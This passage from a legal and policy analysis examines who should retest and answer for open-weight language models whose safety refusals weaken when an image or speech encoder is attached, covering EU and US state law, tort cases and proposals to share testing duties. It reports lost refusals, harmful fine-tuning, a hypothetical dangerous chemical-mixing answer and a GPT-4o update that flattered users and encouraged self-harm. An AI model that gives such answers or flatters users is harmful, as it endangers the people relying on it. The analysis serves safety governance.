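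B may be a manufacturer even if its modification is not substantial, because the Directive also counts anyone who develops a product or presents it under their own name as a manufacturer. On this view, the combined model is a new product and A's backbone is one of its components. This would be worse for B, because a manufacturer is liable for defective components it has built in, whereas a modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect.

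### One injury and four possible defendants

Suppose D sells a household app built on B's model. A customer photographs two cleaning products and asks how much of each to put in a bucket. The model gives amounts without warning that the mixture releases a toxic gas, and the customer is injured. All four parties act commercially, and the new Directive applies to all their products.

| Party | Possible role | Main argument against liability | Useful evidence |
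|---|---|---|---|
| A | Maker of the backbone, a component | The backbone was safe when released, or the design of the combined model caused the defect | Its original text tests |
| B | Maker or modifier of the combined model | The defect was in a part B did not affect | The same request run on the backbone and the combined model |
| C | Maker of the encoder, a component | The encoder worked properly and B's design caused the defect | Tests of whether the encoder captures product labels |
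| D | Maker of the app | The app met the level of safety people can expect | Tests of the finished app with photographs |

The customer can claim the full amount from any liable party, and that party can then seek a contribution from the others. D is the easiest to sue because it put its name on the app and is also liable for a defective component it chose to build in.

B's argument would probably fail, because the dangerous answer involved a picture and B added the ability to process pictures. The argument would be stronger if the customer had typed the product names, B had frozen the backbone and A's original model gave the same dangerous answer. If B had fine-tuned every weight, B would struggle to show that any part of the backbone was unaffected.

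A's liability depends partly on whether a court treats the backbone itself as defective. Hacker and Holweg argue that the developer of a base model generally should not be liable for risks that arise only from how others apply it, unless the developer failed to give adequate instructions or warnings about known limitations. On that view, A should at least state that it tested refusals only with text.

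The Directive makes contractual limits on liability ineffective against an injured person, so the disclaimers in open licences would not defeat the customer's claim. It also states that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A notice like the one A*STAR attaches to its speech models would be relevant to what users can expect but would not be a complete defence.

The outcome changes if B is a hobbyist. The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and uploading software to a public repository does not make it commercial. If D builds such a model into a commercial app, D is liable for the model's defects and B is not. D would have no right under the Directive to recover from B any compensation it pays. The same exemption could protect A or C.

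Many releases fall between these cases. The Directive in principle excludes software supplied by non-profit organisations, probably including research institutes such as Ai2. But a free product can still be part of a commercial activity, so a company that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid services may not be exempt. The restrictions in Meta's licence may rule out the exemption for Llama models.

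A small company that sells its model to D can also agree with D that D will not seek repayment if the model proves defective. The agreement does not stop an injured customer from claiming against the small company.

### How an injured person proves a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider foreseeable use, including some misuse, and the needs of the intended users, such as children. The Directive does not set an acceptable rate of harmful responses. It also provides that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a higher refusal rate in A's backbone would not by itself prove that B's model is defective.

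The customer normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Courts must presume a defect in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required.
- The product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- The damage resulted from an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use.

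The second presumption connects the two laws. Once the high-risk rules apply, a company that attaches an encoder to a high-risk system and breaches the Act's safety requirements will be easier to sue if someone is injured.

A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The customer then only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The European Parliament and Council name machine learning as one source of such complexity and add that claimants need not explain how an AI system works. A record of the conversation, together with published research on lost refusals, might be enough to shift the burden to B. B could then rebut the presumption with retest results.

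The duty to disclose does not require B to run new tests. A court may order B to compile or organise the evidence it has, but if B never tested the model, it has no results to hand over. However, B's ignorance is not a defence, and without results it has little evidence to rebut a presumption.

A manufacturer can escape liability if the defect was impossible to discover with the most advanced scientific knowledge available, regardless of what the manufacturer itself knew. Researchers have published on weakened refusals in image models since at least 2024, so B could hardly argue that nobody could have discovered the problem. Meta's licence, by contrast, requires B to disclose only the dangers it knows about.

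These rules will vary somewhat between countries. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the state-of-knowledge defence altogether, as the Directive allows. Finland and Sweden have also proposed less demanding wording for the presumption on technical complexity, but it is uncertain whether the Directive permits this.

A court could reduce or refuse compensation to a user who deliberately obtained dangerous instructions and was hurt following them. If the user hurt someone else, the user's role would not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, but the victim would still have to establish that the defect helped cause the injury.

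### Matching new providers with new manufacturers

Hacker and Holweg propose aligning the two laws, so that a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its new provider under the AI Act if and only if it also becomes its new manufacturer under the Directive. Companies would then need only one assessment to determine their status under both laws, and the party that must document a model would also be liable for its defects.

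The result depends heavily on which test the two laws share. Under Hacker and Holweg's hybrid test, an encoder that created major risks could make B both provider and manufacturer. Under the Commission's one-third rule, B would normally be neither. The injured customer could still sue D, but B might avoid liability even though it weakened the refusals.

The Directive's wording also makes it hard to apply the one-third rule. The Directive refers to thresholds in product safety law, but the Commission set the one-third rule in non-binding guidelines on model providers' duties, which mostly concern documentation. B could in any case be a manufacturer because it developed the combined model or released it under its own name. A full match would therefore probably require a different test for model providers or an amendment to the Directive.

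There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests separate. Thousands of modifiers would have to complete paperwork for harmless changes if the threshold for provider duties were low. A low threshold for liability costs a modifier little beyond insurance unless its product injures someone, and it gives the modifier a reason to test before release.

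## Modified models in American state law

None of the main state laws on AI models requires B, the integrator, to retest refusals after attaching an encoder. California, New York and Illinois regulate only the developers of very large models, and Colorado regulates tools that influence important decisions about people. California came closest to a rule for modified models in 2024, when its legislature passed a bill that the governor vetoed. Injured people can still sue, and American courts have long decided who pays when someone alters a product's safety features.

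### California's vetoed bill

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill applied to covered models, which took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It listed four kinds of derivative:

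- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with later modifications unrelated to fine-tuning
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million
- a copy "combined with other software".

A backbone with an encoder attached fits the last description. Elsewhere the bill refers to "other software, including other models", so an encoder would have counted as software. That description would have been important for integrators who also fine-tune the backbone, because the clause on fine-tuned copies, read literally, excludes copies that cost $10 million or less, and attaching an encoder costs a tiny fraction of that.

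Under SB 1047, responsibility would have passed to the modifier only if it fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The result would then have been a new covered model, with the modifier as its developer. Attaching the encoder to LLaVA-1.5-13B took at most 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations, so the modifier would have needed about 140,000 times as much compute to reach the threshold. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi quotes an earlier draft that set the threshold at 25% of the original model's compute. The final threshold was a fixed number of operations. It equals 30% of the original compute for a model trained with just over 10²⁶ operations, which is close to the EU's later one-third rule, but only 3% for a model trained with ten times as many.

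Below the limit, A, the base developer, remained responsible. Before training, A had to write a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A also had to describe how its tests assessed later modifications, including combinations with other software. A would therefore have had to consider encoders in advance, but not to test each combination others later published. OpenAI similarly tried to find the worst an attacker could do by retraining gpt-oss, but its tests did not include an encoder.

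The California bill would also have voided contract terms that shifted this liability to others in exchange for access to a model. Meta could not have relied on its licence to make B pay for Meta's own violations of the law. But the bill would have done little to protect everyday refusals, because helping with small frauds does not cause critical harm.

### How SB 53 counts later modifications

The California Legislature's next attempt, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), became law and has been in force since January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold counts the compute used in the original training run and in later changes, such as fine-tuning, that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

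The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this total as cumulative, so A's compute may count toward B's total. If A's backbone took slightly less than 10²⁶ operations and B's training takes it past that limit, B's model is arguably a frontier model. However, the duties fall on a frontier developer, defined as a person who trained such a model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to reach the limit. B did not use A's compute, so on this reading the duties would apply only if B performed 10²⁶ operations itself, which would take the eight chips that trained LLaVA about 1,300 years.

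The other reading counts A's training run towards B's total, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to the cumulative figure. A hobbyist who trained a small adapter for a frontier backbone would then have the same basic duties as the company that built the backbone. This reading is hard to reconcile with the wording about what the person has used, or with the California Legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

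Few backbones are trained with enough computation for the question to arise. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 36 trillion tokens takes about a sixtieth of the limit of 10²⁶ operations. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed that limit, though analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

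### Before releasing a "substantially modified version"

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and the developer's website and a way to contact it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

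SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The law itself does not define a substantial modification, so if A attached an encoder to its own frontier model, its framework might determine whether it had to report again. The basic report would barely change, because it lists types of output but not input, and a model that gains image input still outputs text.

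The law counts making a model available for modification or "combination with other software" as deploying it. A must therefore report when it publishes the weights for others to build on, but it does not have to report again when B combines them with an encoder.

An older California law may apply to B more easily. According to the digest at the front of SB 53, it requires developers to publish documentation about their training data before making a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians. The digest includes no compute threshold, and adding image input is plausibly a substantial modification. B might then have to describe its captions and instruction data, but not its tests.

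### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines frontier models and frontier developers as California does, so the same argument about whose compute counts applies. It also imposes the same duty to report on a substantially modified version of a model.

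The differences between New York's RAISE Act and California's law mostly affect A. In New York, A must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and large developers must register with the state. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

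The act creates no right for private people to sue over violations. It also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a catastrophe, so A could blame B's encoder. The state office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could require large developers to publish which types of input their safety tests covered.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a similar law that also takes effect on 1 January. It adds an annual audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, which is different from retesting models that others have built from the developer's weights.

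### Colorado's test of changed use

Colorado's definition of "intentional and substantial modification" no longer depends on risk. Under the state's 2024 AI Act, a deliberate change counted if it created a new foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. x.AI challenged that act, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless x.AI's challenge delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

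Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a deliberate change counts if it materially changes the system's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. Adding image input to a text assistant could meet that test, whether or not the model still refuses harmful requests. But the modifier becomes a developer under the law only if the change produces a "covered" tool, one that materially influences decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance and health care. Accepting photographs does not by itself make a general image assistant a covered tool.

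A developer of a covered tool must give deployers information about its intended uses, known harmful uses, known limitations and training data. It must also notify them of updates that it knows, or reasonably should know, are likely to materially affect the tool's performance. Adding an encoder to a recruitment tool would probably require such a notice. Neither duty requires testing, and Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that the 2024 act's requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes no longer apply.

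The new law can also leave a modified tool without a responsible developer. An example is the retailer that adds video analysis to its recruitment tool and uses it for staff promotions. The vendor is no longer the developer, because an unaffiliated company has changed the tool's use. The retailer is probably not a developer either, since it uses the tool only internally and the tool was already covered before the change. The retailer still has a deployer's duties, but nobody has to document the modified version. The EU's high-risk rules would probably make the retailer responsible instead.

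The table applies the four laws to an unusually large case. Company A has revenue above $500 million, and its backbone took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. B attaches an encoder cheaply, and D uses the combined model to rank job applicants in Colorado.

| Law | A, base developer | B, integrator | C, encoder developer | D, deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Tests for critical harm, including from derivatives | None | None | None |
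| SB 53 | Safety framework and transparency report for its own release | None, on the better reading | None | None |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, plus registration | None, on the better reading | None | None |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | None, unless it markets the model for such decisions | Documentation, if it markets the model for such decisions | None, unless it designs the encoder for such tools | Notice to applicants, a description of the tool's role in any rejection and, where commercially reasonable, human review |

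Nobody in the table has to retest the combined model's refusals.

### Proposals to override state law

Congress may still replace these rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that senators were negotiating a bill in September that would override state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December, and New York was still preparing to enforce its act in mid-November. A federal duty of care could affect B more than any current state law, but only if it covered companies that modify models as well as those that train them.

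### Negligence and product liability

The RAISE Act leaves existing legal remedies in place, and Colorado's law expressly preserves product liability claims. California also bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The closest precedents on modification concern guards on machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable in negligence or strict product liability because the employer had substantially altered a safe product after the sale and the alteration caused the injury. A could argue by analogy that its model refused harmful requests when released and that B's training weakened those refusals.

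The analogy is imperfect because A publishes its weights so that others can modify them. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court allowed an exception for products that the maker purposely designed to work without a safety feature. An injured user might argue that this exception covers an open model, but A could reply that it permitted modification in general and did not design the refusals to be removable.

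A may still have to warn people. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a meat grinder injured a teenage grocery worker after his employer removed the guard. The court held that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn about foreseeable modifications, even when the modification defeats a claim that the product's design was defective. A could sensibly warn that it tested refusals only with text and that attaching an encoder often weakens them. B could hardly complain about a missing warning if it already knew the research, but D's customers might.

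A and C also supply components. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law, a component supplier is liable if the component is defective and causes harm. It is also liable if it substantially participates in integrating the component into a product, and the integration makes that product defective and causes harm. Publishing weights for strangers to download is probably not substantial participation, but helping B design the adapter might be.

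A federal court in Florida applied this idea to a language model in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case brought by the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after using a chatbot app. The judge allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, because the mother alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its model into the app. The ruling was preliminary and addressed whether the allegations were sufficient. The parties later agreed to settle.

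B is more exposed to liability than A because B designed the combination. Strict product liability generally applies only to businesses that sell or distribute products, so a hobbyist who gives a model away would more likely face a negligence claim. The injured person would have to show that B's failure to take reasonable care caused the injury. Studies since 2024 have made weaker refusals foreseeable, and a basic retest takes a small integrator only a few days, so a jury could find it careless to publish without one.

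Causation would be harder to prove. For the customer who photographed two cleaning products, a retest with only typed requests would not have revealed the danger. The customer would need to show that a reasonable retest would have included dangerous combinations of pictures and questions, and that B would have acted on the result. D could face a similar claim if it sold an app for household photographs without testing it on such photographs.

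## Arguments for placing the duty on each party

Under current law, B mostly decides for itself whether to retest, and the main penalty for deciding badly is a lawsuit after someone gets hurt. People who write about open models disagree about whether that is enough and who should carry any further duty. Nearly all of them have fine-tuning in mind, but much of what they say also applies to encoders. The important difference is that an encoder adds a way of putting requests to the model that the base developer's old tests don't cover, whereas fine-tuning usually leaves the kinds of input unchanged.

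There is little dispute about the general principle. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) calls for responsibility to follow "the actors best placed to manage risk". BSA, a software industry group, asks in its position paper *Best Practices for Information Sharing Along the General Purpose AI Value Chain* (2024) for obligations that match each company's role. The principle is hard to apply because each party is best placed to do a different part of the work.

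### The integrator

B chose to attach the encoder and picked the training data. B is also the first to have the combined model, so only B can test it before release.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, set out the case for duties on anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another organisation's model. They don't discuss encoders, but their definition of a downstream developer is broad enough to include B. With a direct duty, a regulator could act against a risky modification without going through A, and well-meaning modifiers would know what to do. Without one, B can cheaply undo the careful training A did to meet its own legal duties.

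At least one base developer takes a similar view. In November 2026, Z.ai, whose GLM 4.6 is the backbone of Ultravox 0.7, published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers retest the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data, later training or architecture. Attaching an encoder changes the architecture. They wrote the framework for developers of the most capable open models, so applying it to B goes beyond its intended scope. But they also write that a developer's controls "do not travel with the weights", and that those who adapt, host and deploy a model need their own processes. Z.ai has an interest in this position, since it would otherwise have to answer for models it never sees.

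The usual objection to placing the duty on B is that B may be a start-up or one person. Williams and colleagues warn that regulation burdens small companies most. Some would stay out of the market, and others would ignore the rules if they thought enforcement unlikely. B may also know little about how A trained the refusals, and could weaken them without noticing.

This objection is weaker when the weights are open. Williams and colleagues note that a modifier who has the weights may be better equipped to find and fix problems than one who can only use the model through a company's servers. B can also count refusals without A's private data, because public test sets exist.

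The objection is stronger against heavier duties, such as having to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Williams and colleagues worry that there might not be enough qualified people if many more companies had to produce one.

### The base developer

A already has the test questions and the staff, and it knows how it trained the model to refuse. If it publishes its tests and scores once, thousands of integrators can use them. Williams and colleagues expect some duties on base developers to be necessary. They would have A consider likely modifications in its risk assessment and identify which ones raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Placing duties on base developers keeps the number of regulated companies small and builds on work that several of them already do.

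For encoders, the proposal could mean that A attaches a common encoder to its own model before release and reports how the model's refusals change. Any company that trains large language models has enough computing power for one such trial.

Current practice falls well short of this. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of only one frontier open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release with deliberately harmful fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues want such worst-case tests to cover eight kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning and merging models, but they do not list adding an encoder.

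No amount of testing by A could cover every combination. Careful testing with one encoder would reveal little about another, because two versions of the same model can respond to a blank picture in opposite ways.

A also cannot correct a mistake once the weights are public. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, the company reversed an update to GPT-4o, which runs on its own servers, after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. For the same reason, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, many of the duties they list for base developers would be impractical for open models. A cannot monitor what others do with downloaded weights or revoke their access. If A had to answer for every derivative, its safest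 course might be to stop publishing weights.

A narrower duty avoids most of these problems. A can publish its test questions, its scores and a plain statement that it tested refusals only with text, without having any control over later users. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that openness about methods and evaluations matters as well as openness about weights.

### The deployer

D knows who will use the product, what they will ask and which standing instruction the model will receive. It also decides whether to offer the model to the public at all. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a defence of open models, places liability for modified models on their deployers, citing the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. This fits its view that restricting access to weights misses the real problem. However, B can also be liable under the Directive, as a manufacturer.

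But D receives the model last and often knows little about how others made it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a study of small text models, describes organisations that take fine-tuned models from public sites without repeating the original safety training. They must decide whether to use, block or repair a model without full information about how it was trained. A business that downloads an image or speech model has a similar problem, because the developers of combined models rarely publish refusal rates. Even if D finds a problem, it may lack the skill to retrain the model.

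Leaving general tests to deployers would also waste a lot of work. If a thousand businesses each spent three days testing the same model, they would spend 3,000 working days on tests B could do in three.

Even without retraining the model, D can add a filter, limit what the product does or choose another model. If enough customers asked for refusal rates, integrators would have a commercial reason to publish them. That pressure is weak now, because customers who cannot compare models on refusals will probably choose on price and ability. D still needs to test its own configuration in any case.

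### The encoder's supplier

C has less to do with refusals than any other party, but there is still a case for giving it some of the duty. Many combined models use the same few encoders, such as SigLIP 2 and Whisper. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a widely shared base model can spread to everything built on it, and the same could happen with an encoder. C also knows more than B about what its encoder captures and misses.

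A second CERRE paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), proposes that suppliers should have to disclose more when their component has a greater effect on the finished system's risks. The disclosures he lists are the component's intended purpose, known risks, the scope of the supplier's testing, and conditions that make performance worse. For an image encoder, that could include whether it can read small print on a bottle of cleaning fluid, and for a speech encoder, its error rates for different accents.

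Schnurr writes only about high-risk systems under the AI Act, and C is probably exempt from the Act's duty on suppliers if its licence is open. He would narrow that duty further, to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, so C would owe nothing to strangers who download its encoder. However, a voluntary description would take C little effort, and B could use it to choose pictures for its retest.

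### The platforms that host models

Many open models reach their users through a few websites, the best known being Hugging Face, so a platform could influence thousands of integrators at once. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) suggests that hosts check a model's documentation for evidence of appropriate testing and risk assessment. A host could do this during ordinary moderation or, for some models, before allowing the upload, but it would not run any tests itself. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, produced the report after a workshop with GitHub in April 2024.

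Srikumar and colleagues also give the main objections to checks before upload. Developers of open software publish early and revise often, which fits badly with an approval step. A host that approves each model may also look like a publisher instead of a neutral platform.

Scale is another problem. Williams and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models in early 2025. Casper and colleagues, who include a Hugging Face employee, say that model-hosting platforms can struggle even to find and remove models that break their existing rules.

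GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024) calls the Partnership on AI report an important step forward, but this praise does not commit GitHub to checking models before upload.

The AI Act gives little guidance on what platforms owe. According to *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), the Act's drafters hardly considered them. The Act's duties for distributors concern finished systems, while these platforms mostly supply models. Platforms also could not fulfil many of a model provider's duties, because they did not develop the models. Meyers and colleagues think it would be strange to treat a pure repository such as Hugging Face like a commercial platform such as Google's Model Garden, which offered about 130 models together with the computing power to run them. A platform could feasibly check 130 models, but not the 900,000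 on Hugging Face.

For a large repository, a form would be more practical than a review. It could ask anyone who uploads a combined model whether they have retested it with each type of input, and show the answer, or the lack of one, on the download page. B could lie or move to another site, but D would at least see that the figures were missing. Platforms could also pass on news of faults and updates, as Meyers and colleagues suggest, which would help B learn of a fault in its backbone and D of one in B's model.

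### Proposals to divide the work

Most who have studied the question would divide the work. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) says responsibility for open models should be shared among those who train, adapt and host them and those who build applications. In the workshop report, Srikumar and colleagues are more specific. They make the organisation that trained the model primarily responsible for safety evaluations and list those who adapt it or build on it as secondary. They also expected that those who adapt models might deserve closer attention from policymakers as that part of the industry matured.

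That order suits a model that reaches users largely as A released it. When an encoder is attached, reversing the order makes more sense, because A has never had the combined model that needs testing.

Williams and colleagues come closer to a division of duties that would work for encoders. Under their proposed voluntary guidance, A would recommend tests for modified models and give modifiers the information they need to judge whether a change is risky. Modifiers who suspected an increase in risk would assess it, possibly with A, and release the model only if they could reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

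One proposal outlines a binding rule for a small group of modifiers. It would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either intentionally or knowingly altered the safeguards significantly, or had other reasons to believe that the risk might be unacceptable. These modifiers would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable.

An integrator that never retested could say it had not knowingly altered anything, and Meta's disclosure clause has the same weakness. The other route partly fixes this, because an explicit warning from A counts as a reason to believe the risk might be unacceptable. If A's model card warned that adding an encoder could make severe misuse easier, B could no longer claim it did not know of the risk. The rule would still not cover ordinary backbones or everyday refusals.

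Hacker and Holweg call their version federated compliance. They propose joint testing of base and modified models, and a database of general-purpose models and their modifications. Small companies would have simpler duties but would remain liable for harm. If the database recorded refusal rates, D could compare a combined model with its backbone, and A could find combinations that nobody had told it about.

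In Schnurr's scheme for passing on information, D asks B for what it needs and B asks its own suppliers, so D doesn't have to track down everyone whose work is in the model. The scheme relies on contracts, but an open model usually comes with only a licence, so most of the information about it would have to be public.

Developers can train on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes the scores meaningless. Schnurr suggests that a trusted third party could verify sensitive information without disclosing it. Such an organisation could also keep some of A's questions secret and run them on B's model.

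None of these proposals was written for encoders. Combining them for the simple case would give roughly this division:

| Party | Task |
|---|---|
| A, base developer | Publish refusal tests or name public ones, give the backbone's scores and settings, and state which inputs the tests covered |
| C, encoder developer | Describe what the encoder captures and where it fails |
| B, integrator | Run A's tests on the combined model, add tests for the new input and harmless requests, and publish the results |
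| D, deployer | Test the finished product with its own instruction and typical users, and report failures to B |
| Hosting platform | Show whether B has published results, and pass on notices of faults |

A shared duty can easily go undone, and Srikumar and colleagues cite research suggesting that this happens when many organisations contribute to a model. Meyers and colleagues accept that one party should have the main responsibility before release, to avoid duplicated work, but they would have everyone share what the others need to resolve unexpected harms that appear after release. In the division above, B would have that main responsibility for the combined model and D for the finished product. If A published nothing, B would still have to find a public test and run it on the backbone itself.

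### What the evidence shows so far

Some of the disagreement is factual, including whether an integrator can foresee the loss of refusals. There is good evidence that fine-tuning can cause this loss. Williams, Casper and Tse and their respective colleagues all cite experiments in which harmless training data weakened a model's safety training. For encoders, studies of LLaVA and similar models show large losses, but newer models have become stricter about as often as looser. B can therefore foresee that refusals may change, but not in which direction or by how much. This favours measuring each model over attaching the same warning to all of them.

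How much harm results is less clear. In 2025, Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modified model caused concrete harm. They suggest that the link is hard to prove and that news reports rarely mention whether someone modified the model. Opponents of a new duty can fairly ask for better evidence, though cases will stay hard to find while so few integrators measure refusals.

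People hold strong opinions about the burden of retesting but offer few numbers. Srikumar and colleagues call safety evaluations resource-intensive, especially for small organisations, but give no amounts. A basic retest might take a few days. A company could easily spare that time, but a hobbyist who attached an encoder in one weekend would spend longer on the retest than on the project. This is a good argument for a shorter test for small, non-commercial releases. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend simplified evaluation for models well below the frontier.

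The evidence is better on whether B has enough information to retest. Academic teams have measured refusals in dozens of models they did not build, using public questions and published weights. A's private knowledge would help B explain or repair a loss of refusals, but B does not need it to detect one.

The least is known about whether a duty would deter open development. Williams and colleagues consider it a serious risk but leave the economic effects to future research. Schnurr warns that suppliers may withhold components from high-risk systems if their duties are uncertain or excessive, but he has no measurements either. Companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would have to answer such requests, gave his paper support or input, although he states that the views are his own. The AI Act has not yet provided a test, because its duties for model providers cover almost no one who attaches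 an encoder.

The effect would also depend on what the duty required. Requiring a minimum refusal rate could stop a small team from releasing a model. If B only had to run the tests and publish the results, it could still release a model that often failed to refuse harmful requests, and D would know about the failures from the results.
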